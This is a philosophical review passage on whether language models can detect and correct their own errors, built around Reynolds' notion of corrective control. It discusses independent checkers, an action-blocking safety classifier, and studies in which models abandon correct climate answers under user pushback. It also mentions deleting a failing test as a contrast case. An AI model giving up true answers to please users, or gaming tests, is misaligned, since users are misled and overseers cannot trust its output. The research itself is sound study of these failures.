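This reply defeats any argument that a system must check each of its claims. But people can investigate when something goes wrong, while a model working from its weights alone can't look anything up. For example, someone whose passport shows a different birthday from the one she has always celebrated can ask her mother or request the hospital's records.

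### Being connected and being corrected

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, August 2026) builds an account on this difference. Reynolds accepts for the sake of argument that a model's states refer to things, but argues that a system can be connected to the world in this way and still have no means of noticing a new error.

Reynolds assesses what he calls an arrangement, meaning a model together with any records, tools, sensors and reviewers that can affect its output on a given task. He uses "answerable" broadly, for any arrangement whose output can be affected by discrepancies with the facts, including ones that people corrected long ago. For example, Tjio and Levan corrected the accepted number of human chromosomes in 1956, and a model trained today inherits that correction. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability, and it depends on the training text preserving corrections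 that people made by checking the facts. Dense propaganda also leaves lasting traces in a model, but it was shaped by its effect on an audience rather than by such corrections.

An output has live answerability only if a new discrepancy between it and the world can still change it. Whether a sentence meets this condition depends on how it is produced. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has strong support if it comes from a calibrated instrument whose logs and standards would expose a fault. The same sentence has very little support, even if it happens to be true, if a text-only model produces it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports.

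Corrective control is the ability to detect and repair a new error, and Reynolds divides it into five features. For example, suppose a coding agent is writing a program for train times. A night train leaves Paris at 23:00 on the last Saturday in March and takes six hours. The clocks go forward overnight, so it arrives at 6:00, but the program gives 5:00.

- **Target access**: information about the real arrival time reaches the agent, for instance through the railway's timetable.
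- **Detectability**: the agent runs a test that compares 5:00 with 6:00.
- **Checking-route independence**: the expected time comes from the railway. If the agent had worked it out with the same faulty sum, the test would have passed.
- **Attribution**: only trains running on that night fail, which points to the clock change.
- **Effective uptake**: the agent changes its plan and repairs the program, instead of deleting the test.

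All five have to work together. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the warnings, the arrangement can detect errors but can't correct them.

If the European Union abolished the clock change after a model's training ended, the same question about the train would have a different answer, and three arrangements would handle it differently.

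| | Bare model | Assistant with search | Agent that runs tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the new rule could reach it | A user mentions it | It finds a published report | A test uses the new timetable |
| What could expose the error | A contradiction within the conversation | A conflict with the report | A failed test |
| What it could easily miss | Anything new that the user leaves out | An old page, or an error its sources share | Any case the tests leave out |
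| What lasts afterwards | Nothing, unless someone saves it | Nothing, unless someone saves it | The repaired program |

In each case the model's weights stay the same. A user who corrects a chatbot gives it corrective control for one conversation, but the next user gets the old answer. Reynolds makes a similar point about training with automatic checks. While the check runs, it can correct the model's output, but a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't tell whether today's figure is right.

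Search also doesn't automatically connect a system to the relevant fact. An out-of-date index returns a record from the wrong time, and a passage can match a question's wording without answering it. Reynolds calls such a route decorative because it looks like research but doesn't constrain the answer.

This account fits two thought experiments with opposite conclusions about reference. Bender and Koller use the octopus on the telegraph line to argue that a system with only text refers to nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, a person who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen, and argue that his words do refer. Whichever conclusion is right, neither Izzy nor the octopus can correct an error that never shows up in the messages they receive.

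An arrangement can include people, which makes it harder to say what has been achieved. If a doctor checks every figure a chatbot produces, the doctor and the chatbot together may have excellent corrective control, while the chatbot has none. Smith would presumably say the doctor supplies all the judgment. Reynolds limits the arrangement to whatever can still affect the output, because otherwise every chatbot would get credit for all of human science.

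### Two checkers with the same score

Independence is the easiest of the five features to overestimate. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. Two checkers review the claims, and each misjudges 100 of them, so both are 90 percent accurate.

| | Errors it misses | Correct claims it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Checker built from the same model | 70 | 30 |
| Checker built separately | 10 | 90 |

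If people look up every flagged claim, the first checker leaves 70 errors and the second leaves 10. The second takes more work because it flags 180 claims instead of 60. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, so it is more useful to measure what share of the model's errors a checker repeats and how often it raises a false alarm.

Reynolds discusses a real case in which Anthropic's coding agent sends each proposed action to a separate classifier, which blocks any it classifies as destructive or irreversible. The classifier can stop an action the agent would have carried out. Nobody measured whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, so the case shows detection and uptake but not independence. The case also concerns safety, not factual accuracy.

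Comparing checkers is also a good way to test the theory against the objection that search and sensors help simply because they supply more information, and that routes add nothing to the explanation. Reynolds accepts that a broad enough notion of usable information could account for any result. He proposes giving two checkers the same information and the same accuracy but different patterns of error. If the checker whose errors overlap less with the model's corrects more of the model's errors, the amount of information supplied can't explain the difference. So far he has tested the proposed analysis only on simulated data.

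### "I don't think that is right"

Corrections most often reach a chatbot through users' objections. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of how models respond to objections about climate science. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, and some ended up agreeing with users who denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

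*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct answers. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence. Disagreement always came before fabricated evidence, so the answers that were easiest to change had already changed. The results therefore don't show that disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence.

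Giving way to fabricated evidence is also more forgivable than giving way to a bare objection, which offers a well-informed speaker little reason to abandon an established fact. A model with no search tool can't check whether a paper exists, and a person without access to a library might be fooled too.

Reynolds's account suggests an explanation. Whether a rater approves of an answer is a fact, and training on ratings can make a model respond very accurately to that fact. If raters like agreement, the model learns to agree. It is then answerable to something in the world, but to what people approve of rather than to the facts about carbon dioxide it was asked for.

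The climate study can't show by itself whether models respond to evidence, because it challenged only correct answers. A model that never changed its mind would have got a perfect score for resisting pressure. A better measure would compare two probabilities:

P(model revises | good evidence against its claim) − P(model revises | bare objection)

A model scores 0 if it always gives in (1 − 1) or never does (0 − 0). Only a model that distinguishes evidence from pressure scores close to 1. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2026) doesn't supply the first probability either, but it measures the effect of pressure more precisely. It compares a neutral version of each question with one in which an authority asserts a false answer, and measures how far the model's confidence moves from the right answer to the false one. This can detect a shift even when the model's answer stays the same.

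In the climate study, even the strongest systems were right only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. So part of the difficulty is in assessing evidence, apart from any tendency to please users. The models that Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned gave more weight to search results than to argument. Because models also accept false search results, this preference is less sensible than it looks. When the small model that Yu and colleagues studied kept a hypothesis despite recognizing evidence against it, it had detected the discrepancy, in Reynolds's terms, but uptake failed.

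An agent that can run tests can settle a disagreement without trusting either side. If a user says its train program is wrong, the agent can run the program on the disputed night. Researchers could tell two groups of agents that their correct programs were broken, and let only one group run tests. If the agents with tests still abandoned correct programs as often as the others, lack of access to the facts would not explain why they did so.

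### Which arguments a test could change

Tests like these bear on some of the philosophers' arguments more than others.

| Argument | Missing ingredient | Could tests of revision bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | An outside reality to check words against | Yes, for each kind of claim a tool can check |
| Giannakidou and Mari | Evidence from the world | Yes |
| Giannakidou and Mari | A perspective of the speaker's own | Hardly, if only living beings can have one |
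| Hicks and colleagues | Concern for the truth | Only if concern means that truth affects the output |
| Smith | Deference to the world | Partly |
| Haugeland | Something at stake | Not directly |
| Fenoglio | Standing in a human practice | No |

Fenoglio openly accepts the last verdict. In Fenoglio's account, standing is a position that people give to a participant, so an isolated system could not establish it through any performance. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. Doing so would be a decision about whom to hold responsible, and a law could change the system's standing without changing the model's weights or making its answers more accurate.

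Caring and corrective control can also occur separately. Izzy may care deeply about whether what he reads is true, although he has almost no way of checking it. A well-designed thermometer can use a drift monitor to recalibrate itself automatically without caring about anything. If truth requires caring, the thermometer has no truths of its own, however reliable it is. But if the only requirement is that the world can correct a system's claims, Izzy meets it less well than the thermometer does on many questions about his surroundings.

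Smith and Haugeland have a reply that leads to a test. People who care about being right check things that nobody has told them to check, as when a pharmacist goes back to a prescription because the dose seems odd. The free-exploration test by Yang and colleagues comes close to this, since nobody told the models to look for an altered law. Only GPT-6-Astra both found the law and supported it properly. Better results would show that a system looks for errors without prompting, but not that it has anything to lose, since developers could train a system to look for anomalies by rewarding it for finding them.
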